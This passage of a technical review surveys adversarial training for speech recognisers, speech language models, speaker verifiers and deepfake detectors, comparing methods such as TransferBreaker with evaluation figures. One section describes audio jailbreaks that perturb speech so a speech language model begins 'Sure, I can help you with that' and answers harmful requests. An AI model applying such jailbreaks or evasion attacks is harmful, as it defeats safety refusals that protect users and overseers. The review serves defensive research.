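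| MMS-1B | Clean | 15.9 | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| | Transferred attack | 93.1 | 38.0 | 26.4 |
| Average | Clean | 16.4 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| | Transferred attack | 92.6 | 42.8 | 27.8 |

Standard adversarial fine-tuning more than halved the WER under attack, but still left four errors for every ten words, which makes a transcript of little use. TransferBreaker lowered the WER under attack to 27.8%, 8.9 points above its clean WER. Its clean WER was also lower than that of standard adversarial fine-tuning in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and language.

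The loss on clean speech looks larger when compared with the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. The public models had an average clean WER of 24.5% before fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 8.1 points. Standard adversarial fine-tuning lost about half of that improvement, and TransferBreaker lost just under a third.

TransferBreaker also worked with much less data. After fine-tuning with TransferBreaker on about two and a half hours of Finnish, expanded fourfold by altering the recordings, Whisper-Medium had a WER of 26.0% under attack and 17.6% on clean speech, compared with 96.3% and 15.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Vietnamese, the WERs were 34.6% under attack and 22.1% on clean speech, compared with 94.3% and 20.7%. There was no standard adversarially trained model to compare with in either language.

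### Training on attacks against the public model

TransferBreaker has three parts. The most important one is a change in where the training perturbations come from. Standard training attacks the private model as it learns. Nafez and colleagues instead attack a frozen copy of the public model and train the private model to transcribe the result correctly:

$$\delta_{\text{pub}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{pub}}(x+\delta,\,y), \qquad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L_{\text{priv}}(x+\delta_{\text{pub}},\,y)\big]$$

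Here *L*ₚᵤᵦ is the public model's loss and *L*ₚᵣᵢᵥ the private model's. The frozen copy never changes, and the attack always starts from zero, so a developer could in principle compute these perturbations once and reuse them in every epoch.

The first-order approximation shows how the two kinds of training differ. Let *g* be the gradient of the private model's loss with respect to the waveform, and *b* the gradient of the public model's loss. Standard training adds the familiar gradient penalty, shown first, and training on the public model's perturbations adds the second:

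$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \sum_i g_i \,\operatorname{sign}(b_i)$$

The first penalty is small only if the private model's loss is nearly flat in every direction, whereas the second is small whenever the loss is flat in the one direction in which the public model is weakest. Training can reduce the second penalty without shrinking the gradient, by making *g* and *b* differ in sign at enough samples for the positive and negative terms to cancel. The private model then resists the public model's perturbations but may remain just as sensitive to others.

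Nafez and colleagues argue that the narrower target suits speech recognition. A recogniser makes a long series of predictions, and Whisper chooses each one from more than 50,000 tokens. In their view, flattening the loss in every direction therefore over-constrains the model and reduces accuracy, even though an attacker who has only the public model can't find most of those directions.

The results fit part of this argument. On the three models where they tested the change by itself, it lowered average WER under the transferred attack from 42.6% to 27.3%. Clean WER also fell, from 21.2% to 18.9%, as one would expect if standard training had constrained the models too much.

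Doubling standard training from four epochs to eight lowered WER on attacked Polish speech from 44.0% to 41.5% for Whisper-Medium and from 33.7% to 31.4% for the wav2vec model. Four epochs of training on the public model's perturbations gave WERs of 22.4% and 24.0%, respectively. More standard training is therefore unlikely to close the gap, at least for Whisper.

However, most of the improvement under attack has a simpler explanation. The training and test perturbations come from the same frozen model and nearly the same algorithm, so the private model was trained on perturbations much like those used to test it. This would help even if the broad target did no harm. Hossen and Hei saw the same effect with DeepSpeech, which was robust to the kind of perturbations it had been trained on but not to new ones.

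That failure also occurs, in a milder form, under white-box attacks on the private models. For Whisper-Medium and the wav2vec model in Polish and Portuguese, WER averaged 65.6% after training on the public model's perturbations alone and 57.6% after standard adversarial fine-tuning. Training on the public model's perturbations alone gives more protection against an attacker who has only the public model, but less against a stronger attacker with access to the private one.

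### Mixed gradients and a penalty on the encoder

An attacker who knows about the defence can fine-tune the same public model in the same way on other recordings. This produces a surrogate for the private model, and the attacker can compute the surrogate's gradients. A recogniser whose adversarial training used only perturbations computed on the public model remains vulnerable to this attack, with an average word error rate of 56.7% in Polish and Portuguese.

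The second part of TransferBreaker addresses this by looking for perturbations that harm both the public and the private model. At step *k* of *n*, the attack combines their gradients, each divided by its L1 norm so that neither dominates:

$$\Big(1-\frac{k}{2n}\Big)\frac{b}{\|b\|_1} + \frac{k}{2n}\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_1}$$

With ten steps, the private model's gradient has a weight of 5% at the first step and 50% at the last. The reasoning is that a perturbation computed on a surrogate must work on two different models to succeed, so training should concentrate on weaknesses that several models share. For each batch, the program chooses at random between these mixed perturbations and those computed on the public model alone.

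The third part acts on the encoder's internal features. Nafez and colleagues noticed that recordings with more transcription errors under attack also tended to have encoder features that the attack had moved further from their clean values. They therefore added a penalty on that distance. With *h* for the encoder's output and *d* for the number of values in it, the full training loss is

$$L_{\text{priv}}(x) + 4\,L_{\text{priv}}(x+\delta) + \frac{2.5}{d}\,\big\|h_{\text{priv}}(x+\delta) - h_{\text{pub}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

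The penalty compares the private model's features for the perturbed recording with the public model's features for the clean one. For Whisper-Medium in Polish, WER under the transferred attack was 28.4% without a penalty, 26.6% with the private model's own clean features as the reference, and 24.2% with the public model's. The public model's fixed features may help more because they also keep the private encoder from drifting away from what it learned in pretraining.

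The penalty makes the encoder's features move much less under attack, but a larger reduction in movement doesn't always bring a larger reduction in errors. In the wav2vec model for Polish, the estimated squared movement fell by about 90%, while WER fell only from 26.5% to 24.8%. In Whisper-Medium, the movement fell by two-thirds and WER fell by more, from 28.4% to 24.2%.

### What each part contributes

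The next table breaks down the results by part, giving WER in percent averaged over Whisper-Medium, the wav2vec model and MMS-1B in Polish and Portuguese. The surrogate attack comes from a model that the attacker trained with TransferBreaker on public audiobooks.

| Training perturbations | Clean | Attack on public model | Attack on surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (private model only) | 17.2 | 37.6 | 45.0 |
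| Public model only | 15.2 | 23.0 | 56.7 |
| Public model, with encoder penalty | 15.2 | 21.2 | 56.0 |
| Public model and standard | 16.5 | 28.9 | 45.2 |
| Public model and mixed gradients | 15.9 | 26.6 | 44.5 |
| All three parts (TransferBreaker) | 15.8 | 24.0 | 43.1 |

The best defence against an attacker who has only the public model is the second simplest, which combines perturbations from that model with the encoder penalty. Using mixed gradients raises WER under this attack from 21.2% to 24.0% but lowers it under the surrogate attack from 56.0% to 43.1%.

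Training on both standard and public-model perturbations, without mixing the gradients, gives a much lower WER than standard training under the transferred attack and almost the same WER under the surrogate attack. The reduction is about two-thirds of TransferBreaker's advantage over standard training against the transferred attack. A developer who already trains adversarially could get much of the benefit by adding perturbations from the public model.

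The details of the mixing also have less support than the general idea. Nafez and colleagues explain that the attack should begin with the public model's gradient and shift towards the private one's. When they reversed the order for Whisper-Medium in Polish, WER under the surrogate attack was 44.8%, close to the 44.1% for the intended order. Constant equal weights gave 49.0%. If the direction of the shift mattered, the reversed order should have done worse than constant weights.

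Some of these differences may be due to chance. The study has no error bars, because repeating adversarial fine-tuning on such large models would have required too much computation. Chance could explain a gap of one or two points in a single model, but not the 15-point gap between standard training and TransferBreaker, which has the same sign in all twelve combinations.

### Better-informed attackers

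TransferBreaker's advantage shrinks as the attacker learns more. Under the surrogate attack, its WER is 43.1%, only 1.9 points lower than with standard training. But it beat the simple combination of standard and public-model perturbations in all six cases, which suggests that mixed gradients and the encoder penalty together give a small but real benefit.

Nafez and colleagues also measured how TransferBreaker's WER changed with what the attacker had access to. Averaged over Whisper-Medium and the wav2vec model in Polish and Portuguese, the WER was 25.9% with only the public model, 44.6% with a surrogate trained on audiobooks, 49.1% with a surrogate trained on the private model's own data and differing only in its random seed, and 57.8% with full access to the private model.

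The attacker therefore gains most by moving from the public model to a surrogate trained on someone else's recordings. This takes only a description of the defence, public speech data and a graphics card, none of which is secret. Keeping the training data private reduces the attacker's gain by 4.5 points, and keeping the weights private reduces it by another 8.7.

Under white-box attack, standard adversarial fine-tuning left WERs between 54.1% and 61.6%, and TransferBreaker was within one point of it in every case. Neither method makes a recogniser safe to use once an attacker has its weights, even at a noise level that leaves the words clear to a listener.

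The main test attack isn't the strongest available. Applying a small random change to the audio, such as a shift in time or pitch, at every attack step helps perturbations transfer to other models. In the six Polish and Portuguese cases, this raised TransferBreaker's average WER from 24.0% to 26.0%. Another attack targeted weaknesses shared by six checkpoints of the surrogate. It took about twelve times as much computation as the ordinary surrogate attack and resulted in a WER about two points higher. Such small increases probably wouldn't change the ranking of defences, but Nafez and colleagues didn't run the random-change attack against standard training, so the size of TransferBreaker's lead under it is unknown.

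### Invented sentences and broken words

The text that Whisper invents under attack is harder to notice than the broken words of a CTC model. In one Polish example from a CTC model, "zbiory byty obfite" became "z biory ble o bfte". A reader can see at once that this is wrong and may even guess the original.

After standard adversarial fine-tuning, Whisper-Medium and the wav2vec model had fairly similar WERs under the transferred attack, at 48.4% and 41.4%. But Whisper-Medium's character error rate was 23.6%, compared with 12.9% for the wav2vec model, so its wrong words were much further from the correct ones. TransferBreaker nearly removed this difference, with character error rates of 10.0% and 9.4%. WER therefore understates TransferBreaker's benefit for Whisper, since fewer of the remaining errors replace whole words or phrases.

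### Babble noise and phone compression

Nafez and colleagues ran two small tests without an attacker, both in Polish. One added babble, the sound of many people talking at once, at an SNR of 15 dB. The other passed the recordings through AMR-NB, a codec for mobile phone calls, at 6.7 kilobits per second. The table shows WER in percent.

| Model | Training | Clean | Babble | Phone codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
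| Whisper-Medium | Ordinary | 9.6 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| | TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Ordinary | 12.2 | 22.6 | 29.1 |
| | TransferBreaker | 16.8 | 20.7 | 25.1 |
| MMS-1B | Ordinary | 8.9 | 15.6 | 20.1 |
| | TransferBreaker | 10.7 | 14.1 | 17.2 |

TransferBreaker gave a lower WER in five of the six degraded conditions and a higher WER on all the clean speech. Sun and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2018 with a much smaller recogniser and single-step perturbations. A call centre that receives only compressed phone audio might benefit from adversarial fine-tuning even if nobody attacks its recogniser.

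The comparison does not include ordinary fine-tuning on recordings with added noise or phone compression, which would probably also improve these results. This would require far less computation, because TransferBreaker takes about 1.8 times as long as standard adversarial fine-tuning, which is itself about seven times slower than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Whisper-small in English and Chinese

Liao and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained recognisers through a public model, and standard training did better in their tests. They fine-tuned Whisper-small adversarially on English audiobooks and on Mandarin speech, then computed 50-step attacks only on undefended versions. The table compares the undefended model with the one trained on the usual cross-entropy loss. It gives WERs for English and character error rates for Chinese, all in percent.

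| Attack | English, undefended → trained | Chinese, undefended → trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 → 5.7 | 6.3 → 5.5 |
| PGD | 61.1 → 8.7 | 69.0 → 15.1 |
| With momentum | 77.7 → 16.2 | 79.9 → 23.3 |
| With momentum and gradients from nearby points | 78.8 → 30.3 | 80.4 → 31.3 |

The three attacks do similar damage to the undefended English model, with WERs from 61% to 79%. On the adversarially trained model, the strongest attack produces more than three times the WER of plain PGD. Momentum and the use of nearby gradients make an attack less dependent on the quirks of the model it was computed on, so it transfers better to other models. Testing transfer with plain PGD alone would have made adversarial training look like an almost complete defence.

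Momentum attacks allow a rough comparison with the larger study. They raised the trained Whisper-small's WER in English by 10.5 points over its clean WER. In the experiments of Nafez and colleagues, they raised Whisper-Medium's by about 29 points after standard training. Whisper is far more accurate in English than in Polish, Portuguese or Arabic, and the English audiobooks supplied roughly three times as much training speech. The perturbations also differed in size, because Liao and colleagues set them using automatic audio-quality scores instead of a fixed SNR. The experiments can't separate the effects of these differences.

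Two training variants did slightly worse than the plain version under the strongest attack. The variant that gives some examples more weight than others had an English WER of 34.5%, and the one that uses attacks designed to transfer had 39.1%.

### Speech language models

Speech language models answer spoken questions in text, so an attacker can aim for worse than a bad transcript. A jailbreak attack perturbs the audio so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

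Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025), in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, tested adversarial training against jailbreak attacks. They joined a speech encoder to Google's public language model FLAN-T5, in versions with 800 million and 3 billion parameters. The attack uses PGD to make the model's answer begin with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help you with that". It sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbations, but the SNR stayed above 50 dB, so they were far quieter than those in the recogniser studies.

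Alexos and colleagues alternated between two kinds of training epoch. In one, they perturbed spoken harmful questions to elicit compliance and trained the model to refuse them anyway. In the other, they trained it to answer harmless questions helpfully. The harmful questions totalled only four hours of synthetic speech, and the harmless ones up to 150 hours. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the network.

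The main comparison is with safety tuning, which trains the model to refuse the same harmful questions without perturbing them. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions answered safely. The attack had full access to each model and took 50 steps.

| Model | Training | No attack | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | No safety training | 59.1 | 12.1 |
| | Safety tuning | 97.0 | 48.5 |
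| | Adversarial training | 100.0 | 71.2 |
| 800 million parameters | No safety training | 48.4 | 4.5 |
| | Safety tuning | 85.3 | 7.6 |
| | Adversarial training | 90.7 | 33.3 |

Safety tuning looked nearly perfect for the larger model until the model was attacked. Under attack, 47 of the 66 test answers stayed safe with adversarial training, compared with 32 without it. That difference is probably too large to be chance, though 66 synthetic questions can't measure it precisely. The attack had mostly stopped improving by 100 steps, so the result doesn't depend on stopping it early.

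The amount of harmless speech made a large difference. With 25 hours, the larger model gave safe answers only 18.2% of the time under attack, worse than after safety tuning. The smaller model did best with 50 hours, at 33.3%, and fell to 19.7% with 150. Alexos and colleagues suggest that the smaller model overfitted. The 33.3% is also somewhat optimistic, because it is the best of three settings tested on so few questions.

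All the safety rates are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers caught only 65% of the unsafe ones when Alexos and colleagues checked it against human labels on 100 answers. They measured whether answers were relevant to the question, but not how often the trained models refused harmless requests. This matters because training on perturbed questions paired with refusals could encourage a model to refuse too much, and such a model can still score well on safety.

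These models can also be defended without retraining. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's internal activations while it is answering, and reports up to 99% robustness to jailbreak perturbations with little loss of usefulness.

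## Attacks on adversarially trained speaker models

In *Adversarial Regularization for End-to-End Robust Speaker Verification*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2019) applied adversarial training to an end-to-end speaker verifier, in which a single network maps recordings to a score. At the time, most published work on speaker verifiers dealt only with attacks. They used adversarial examples as a regulariser, an extra loss term that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

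They compared two ways of choosing the perturbation. One was FGSM. The other, local distributional smoothness, needs no correct label. It looks for the small perturbation that changes the network's output probabilities the most and penalises that change:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big)$$

On TIMIT, a small collection of read American English sentences, FGSM regularisation lowered the equal error rate (EER) by a relative 18.89% on unaltered recordings and 30.11% on adversarial ones. The smoothness penalty gave relative reductions of 5.54% and 22.12%. Even with FGSM regularisation, an EER of 40% under attack would fall only to about 28%, which is too high for a bank to rely on the verifier.

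The robustness test was also weak. As Jati and colleagues point out, the only attack was FGSM, applied to frequency features instead of the waveform. The test therefore used much the same one-step perturbations as training.

### Identifying 251 speakers under attack

Jati and colleagues used stronger attacks and applied them to the waveform, but they tested speaker identification. Their data was 100 hours of LibriSpeech read by 251 people. They trained a convolutional network with 219,000 parameters on 90% of each speaker's recordings and tested it on the rest. In training and in most of the main tests, the attacks could change each waveform sample by at most 0.002.

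Besides FGSM and PGD, the evaluation included two attacks that Carlini and Wagner designed for images. These reduce the gap between the network's output for the true speaker and its highest output for any other speaker, while keeping the perturbation small. One version measures the perturbation by the largest change to any sample (the L∞ norm), and the other by the square root of the sum of squared changes (the L2 norm). The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

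| Training | Clean | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner L∞ | PGD-100 | Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM | 82 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 96 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD-10 | 92 | 73 | 58 | 43 | 9 |

Only PGD training gave any protection against the 100-step attack, and that protection was partial. The network identified the correct speaker in 43% of the attacked recordings, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. PGD training also lowered accuracy on clean recordings by two percentage points.

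FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by 12 points, and the trained network did worse than the undefended one even against FGSM attacks. The gains that Wang and colleagues measured with FGSM are therefore weak evidence of how their verifier would have performed against PGD.

Jati and colleagues trained this network with ten attack steps, the most they could manage, and that seems to have been enough. Its accuracy was about 48% under PGD-10, 45% under PGD-20 and 43% under PGD-100, so longer attacks lowered it only slightly. Joshi and colleagues' recognisers, trained with seven steps, lost far more accuracy when the attack grew to 500 steps.

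Lipschitz regularisation limits how fast the network's output can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant of *K* if its output never changes by more than *K* times the change in its input. The method searches for a nearby input *x̃* at which the output differs sharply, and adds a penalty whenever the ratio exceeds *K*:

$$\left[\frac{\|f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\|_1}{\|x-\tilde{x}\|_2}-K\right]_+$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of log-probabilities for the speakers, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The method gave the best clean accuracy, 96%, but the network had no resistance to PGD-100, possibly because the search used a single iteration and could miss steep regions that a longer attack finds. The method also needed 2,500 epochs to converge, compared with 30 for the others.

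Adding white noise to the training recordings raised clean accuracy from 94% to 95%. Accuracy fell from 25% to 17% under FGSM and stayed at zero under PGD-100.

Accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to the L2 attack because the attack has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest perturbation that works, so it can defeat a more resistant network by using a larger one. Jati and colleagues suggest that training against L∞ perturbations doesn't prepare a network for L2 ones, but the 9% accuracy under the L2 attack is weak evidence for this. The size of the perturbation would be more informative, but they give an average SNR of about 75 dB for the attack without separating the undefended network from the defended ones.

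Perturbations also transferred between two undefended networks, the second about twenty times as large as the first and of a type common in speaker verification. PGD perturbations computed on the small network cut the large one's accuracy from 87% to 36%, and perturbations computed on the large network cut the small one's from 98% to 8%. An attacker can therefore greatly reduce an undefended speaker model's accuracy without having its weights.

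### Perturbations built from three losses

Several of the same researchers tried to strengthen PGD training by changing the loss that the attack maximises. Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, argue that a network becomes more robust if its training perturbations are more varied as well as stronger. Their attack maximises the sum of three terms:

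$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{CE}}(\tilde{x}, y) + L_{\text{FS}}(x, \tilde{x}) + L_{\text{M}}(\tilde{x}, y)$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which pushes a recording towards the boundary with other speakers.

The feature-scattering term, *L*FS, uses no labels. It compares the network's outputs for a whole batch of clean recordings with its outputs for the perturbed batch. The cost of pairing clean recording *i* with perturbed recording *j* is one minus the cosine of the angle between their outputs. The term is the lowest total cost of matching one batch to the other:

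$$L_{\text{FS}} = \min_{T}\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\big(1-\cos(f(x_i), f(\tilde{x}_j))\big)$$

*T*ᵢⱼ is the share of recording *i* that the matching assigns to recording *j*. Maximising this cost moves the whole perturbed batch away from the clean one while accounting for how the recordings relate to each other. This term doesn't use the labels, so by itself it avoids label leaking.

The margin term, *L*M, comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack. It raises the output for the highest-scoring wrong speaker relative to the true one, which pushes the model toward the error that is easiest to cause. Pal and colleagues use the hybrid loss only to generate the perturbations. They update the weights with ordinary cross-entropy on the clean and perturbed recordings.

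They used the same 251 speakers, data split, network type and limit of 0.002. The table gives accuracy in percent under white-box attacks. All the attacks except FGSM took 40 steps, and PGD was used to optimize the Carlini-Wagner loss within the same budget.

| Training perturbations | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55 | 6.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
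| FGSM | 97.64 | 57.04 | 9.59 | 12.37 | 77.50 |
| PGD-10 | 97.30 | 88.78 | 75.55 | 75.34 | 96.35 |
| Feature scattering | 96.12 | 82.85 | 53.19 | 32.54 | 96.47 |
| Hybrid | 97.68 | 90.06 | 78.84 | 78.52 | 96.67 |

The hybrid method improved on PGD training by 3.29 points under the PGD attack and 3.18 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack. It removed about one in eight of the remaining errors and slightly raised clean accuracy. Pal and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

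Feature scattering is a weak source of training perturbations when used alone. The network trained on them scored 96.47% under feature-scattering attacks but 32.54% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Testing it only against feature scattering would have made it seem almost immune to attack.

Pal and colleagues also trained networks with each term alone and with each pair. Cross-entropy was the most effective single term and feature scattering the least. Of the pairs, cross-entropy with feature scattering did best under PGD-10, while the margin term with feature scattering did best under the ten-step Carlini-Wagner attack. Feature scattering, which doesn't use labels, therefore seems useful mainly as a supplement to a term that does. All three terms together did better than any single term or pair against both attacks.

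The training recipe may matter more than the choice of loss. With PGD-10 training, Pal and colleagues got 75.55% accuracy under PGD-40, and accuracy stayed fairly stable up to 100 steps. Jati and colleagues got 43% under PGD-100 from the same kind of training. That difference is about ten times the gain from the hybrid loss. Pal and colleagues trained for 200 epochs instead of 30, with a different optimiser and a learning rate that fell in stages. No experiment tested these changes one at a time, but their network had clearly learned the task better, with 99.55% clean accuracy instead of 94%.

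High accuracy under attack can also come from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to an attacker although harmful perturbations still exist. Pal and colleagues ran three checks for it. Transferred attacks did less damage than white-box ones, multi-step attacks did more damage than FGSM, and accuracy approached zero as they raised the perturbation budget. All three results are expected when a network's gradients are still useful to an attacker.

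The transfer results are encouraging. When the perturbations came from an undefended network, the PGD-trained network kept 97.30% accuracy, the same as its clean score, and the hybrid one kept 97.58%. When they came from the network trained on feature scattering, the scores were 96.47% and 97.06%. Transferred attacks usually did much more harm to adversarially trained speech recognisers, but those models have to get a whole transcript right rather than a single label.

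### From identification to verification

Jati et al. and Pal et al. both left speaker verification for later work. Their results are still relevant to it because most verifiers take their embeddings from an identification network. If adversarial training makes that network's output more stable, it probably makes the embedding more stable too.

Speaker identification is a less strict test of the embedding than verification. A perturbed recording can move far towards another speaker and still be identified correctly, as long as its own speaker remains the closest. A verifier compares the score with a fixed threshold, so the same shift can change its decision.

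A small example shows the difference. Suppose that embeddings contain only two numbers and that the verifier accepts any score above 0.5. The victim has enrolled with **v** = (0.28, 0.96), and the attacker's own voice gives **a** = (1, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine score is the sum of the products of their entries, 0.28, and the verifier rejects the attacker. A perturbation then moves the attacker's embedding to **u** = (0.86, 0.51), which also has a length of about 1:

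$$\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v} = 0.86 \times 0.28 + 0.51 \times 0.96 \approx 0.73, \qquad \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{a} = 0.86$$

The score of 0.73 is above the threshold, so the verifier accepts the attacker as the victim. But the recording still matches the attacker's own voice better than the victim's, so an identifier choosing between the two would correctly pick the attacker. This would count as a successful defence in an accuracy test.

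The perturbation needn't be loud. The first-order approximation for the loss also applies to the score *s*, which a budget of ε can therefore raise by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x s\|_1$$

Three seconds of speech contain 48,000 samples. If the score's gradient averages 0.005 per sample and ε is 0.002, the score can rise by 0.48, slightly more than the 0.45 in the example.

The attacks also differ in their goal. Jati and colleagues and Pal and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model scores any of 250 other speakers highest. An impostor has to match one particular customer. Lan and colleagues treat every attack on a verifier as targeted because the system has only two possible answers. Matching one chosen voice is harder than matching any of 250, so the identification results may understate robustness in this respect, even though they overstate it by ignoring the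 threshold.

Adversarial training also flattens the loss only around training recordings. A verifier's users are usually not in its training data, so the embedding may be less stable around their voices.

A direct test would set the threshold on ordinary speech, use full access to the verifier to perturb impostors' recordings, and count how many the verifier accepts. *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems* (2019) explains that false acceptances matter more than false rejections here because real attackers are mostly impostors, and random noise can already make a verifier reject its owner. The EER under attack is a less direct measure because calculating it means choosing a new threshold to suit the attacked scores, which an operator can't do in advance.

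There is little published evidence on attacks against adversarially trained speaker models. *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2023), a review of defences, cites only three works on adversarial training of speaker models, including those of Wang and colleagues and Jati and colleagues. As of late 2026, no study appears to have reported the false acceptance rate of an adversarially trained verifier under a strong multi-step attack.

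Tests are lacking even though verifiers are vulnerable without a defence. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021), an attack on the waveform raised an undefended verifier's EER from 2.88% to over 70%. Recent work on defences has largely turned to processing the input. One reason, given by Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, is that adversarial training requires new adversarial examples and retraining for every verifier.

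### An adversarially trained speaker encoder

The closest evidence comes from speech synthesis. Some systems imitate a voice from a short sample, which they turn into an embedding with the same kind of speaker encoder that a verifier uses. If an attacker perturbs the sample, the system may speak in someone else's voice. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) adversarially fine-tuned such an encoder in *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding ...* and also measured its EER as a verifier.

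For each recording in a training batch, they picked another speaker at random and used PGD to perturb the recording so that its embedding moved towards that speaker's. They then trained the encoder to assign the perturbed recording to its true speaker. This attack works on cosine similarity, so it resembles an attack on a verifier more closely than those Jati and colleagues used. They also trained a second version on perturbations made with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, but this attack proved weaker than PGD.

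In the table, an attack succeeds if the perturbed recording's embedding is closer to the target speaker's than to any other speaker's. The similarities are average cosine scores under PGD.

| Encoder | EER on ordinary speech | PGD success | Similarity to source | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.957% | 100% | 0.074 | 0.959 |
| Trained on Adam perturbations | 2.350% | 37.85% | 0.618 | 0.546 |
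| Trained on PGD perturbations | 4.626% | 4.02% | 0.781 | 0.392 |

PGD training cut the attack success rate from 100% to about 4%, a larger improvement than in either identification study. The retrained synthesiser's output from attacked samples had an average similarity of 0.331 to the source speaker, close to the 0.370 that the original system reached without an attack.

However, the success rate is weak evidence about verification because, as illustrated above, it measures which speaker is closest. The average similarity to the target was still 0.392, and whether a verifier would accept such a recording depends on the verifier's threshold. Li and colleagues report neither a threshold nor a false acceptance rate under attack, but they note that similarity to the target stayed relatively high after adversarial training.

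Accuracy on ordinary speech fell sharply. At an EER of 4.626%, the system accepts nearly five times as many impostors using unperturbed speech as before and turns away nearly five times as many customers. The large perturbations used in training may explain part of this loss. Li and colleagues allowed each sample to change by up to 5% of the recording's peak, a limit they chose to speed up training. If the peak is six times the RMS level, a perturbation at that limit throughout has an SNR of only about 10 dB, compared with about 30 dB for Jati and colleagues. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned for just three epochs and without the added noise and reverberation of the original training, which may have hurt the encoder's accuracy independently of the attack.

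The robust figures are also open to doubt. The attacked recordings came from VoxCeleb2, which supplied the training data, so the encoder may have been trained on the same speakers. Li and colleagues describe the attacks as white-box but don't say whether they recomputed the perturbations against each fine-tuned encoder. If they reused perturbations computed against the original encoder, the 4% comes from a transfer attack.

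### Detectors of synthetic and replayed speech

An impostor can also attack without adversarial perturbations, by playing a recording of the victim or cloning the victim's voice. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, consider cloned voices a more mature threat than adversarial perturbations because they work without access to the model. Many systems therefore pair the verifier with a spoofing detector, a second model that decides whether a recording is genuine. An attacker can then perturb the cloned speech to fool the detector.

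Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV*, were among the first to adversarially train detectors of spoofed speech. They trained two convolutional networks using synthetic and voice-converted speech from ASVspoof 2019, a public competition. After ordinary training, they continued training with ten-step PGD examples until the loss converged.

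| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | Ordinary | 99.97% | 48.32% |
| | Adversarial | 99.75% | 92.40% |
| VGG | Ordinary | 99.99% | 37.06% |
| | Adversarial | 99.99% | 98.60% |

These are the best figures in this area, but they come from the easiest test. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose test recordings made with the same synthesis methods as the training set. A real detector will meet methods developed after it was trained. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022), a review, adds that PGD was the only attack tested and that the defence may do worse against others.

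Accuracy is a poor measure for this data because about nine in ten test recordings are fake, so a detector that called everything fake would score about 90%. SENet could therefore have made many errors on genuine speech and still scored 92.40% under attack. The EER avoids this problem by weighing errors on fake and genuine speech equally.

In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022), Kawa, Plata and Syga reported EERs and used more varied data, with fakes from over 100 synthesis methods. They fine-tuned a small detector called LCNN on three attacks: FGSM, an L2 version of PGD, and FAB, which searches for the nearest decision boundary. Their training program tracks the recent loss under each attack and picks the harder ones more often. It also reserves some batches for unaltered speech, and without them the detector did worse overall.

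The next table gives LCNN's EER in percent. Each figure under attack is the mean over the three attacks at three strengths. Kawa and colleagues computed the transferred perturbations on two other detectors, SpecRNet and RawNet3, and applied them to LCNN.

| Source of the perturbations | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| LCNN itself (white-box) | 78.7 | 12.4 |
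| SpecRNet | 20.0 | 13.1 |
| RawNet3 | 5.7 | 9.6 |

Adversarial training removed most of the damage from white-box attacks, but it almost quadrupled the EER on unaltered speech, to 8.8%, which Kawa and colleagues still call satisfactory. It would be a poor choice for an operator who expects few attacks, since the adversarially trained detector also did worse on average against the weak attacks from RawNet3. The white-box result is probably optimistic, because the detector was trained and tested on the same three attacks, and PGD took only ten steps.

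*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), a later benchmark, found a smaller benefit. It covers gradient-based attacks and simple changes such as pitch shifts, filtering and coarser quantisation. After adversarial training, the average EER was 28% for two detectors that work on raw audio and 18% for two that work on spectrograms. All four did better on average than they had without the training, but still worse than before any attack.

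### Training against filters

Like additive perturbations, filters can fool a detector. An attack called Malafide learns a single short filter that strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, then applies it to every fake recording. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (Alavi, 2026) reports that this attack raised the EER of a strong detector from 0.5% to 14.0% on ASVspoof 2019 and from 11.0% to 37.2% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech found online.

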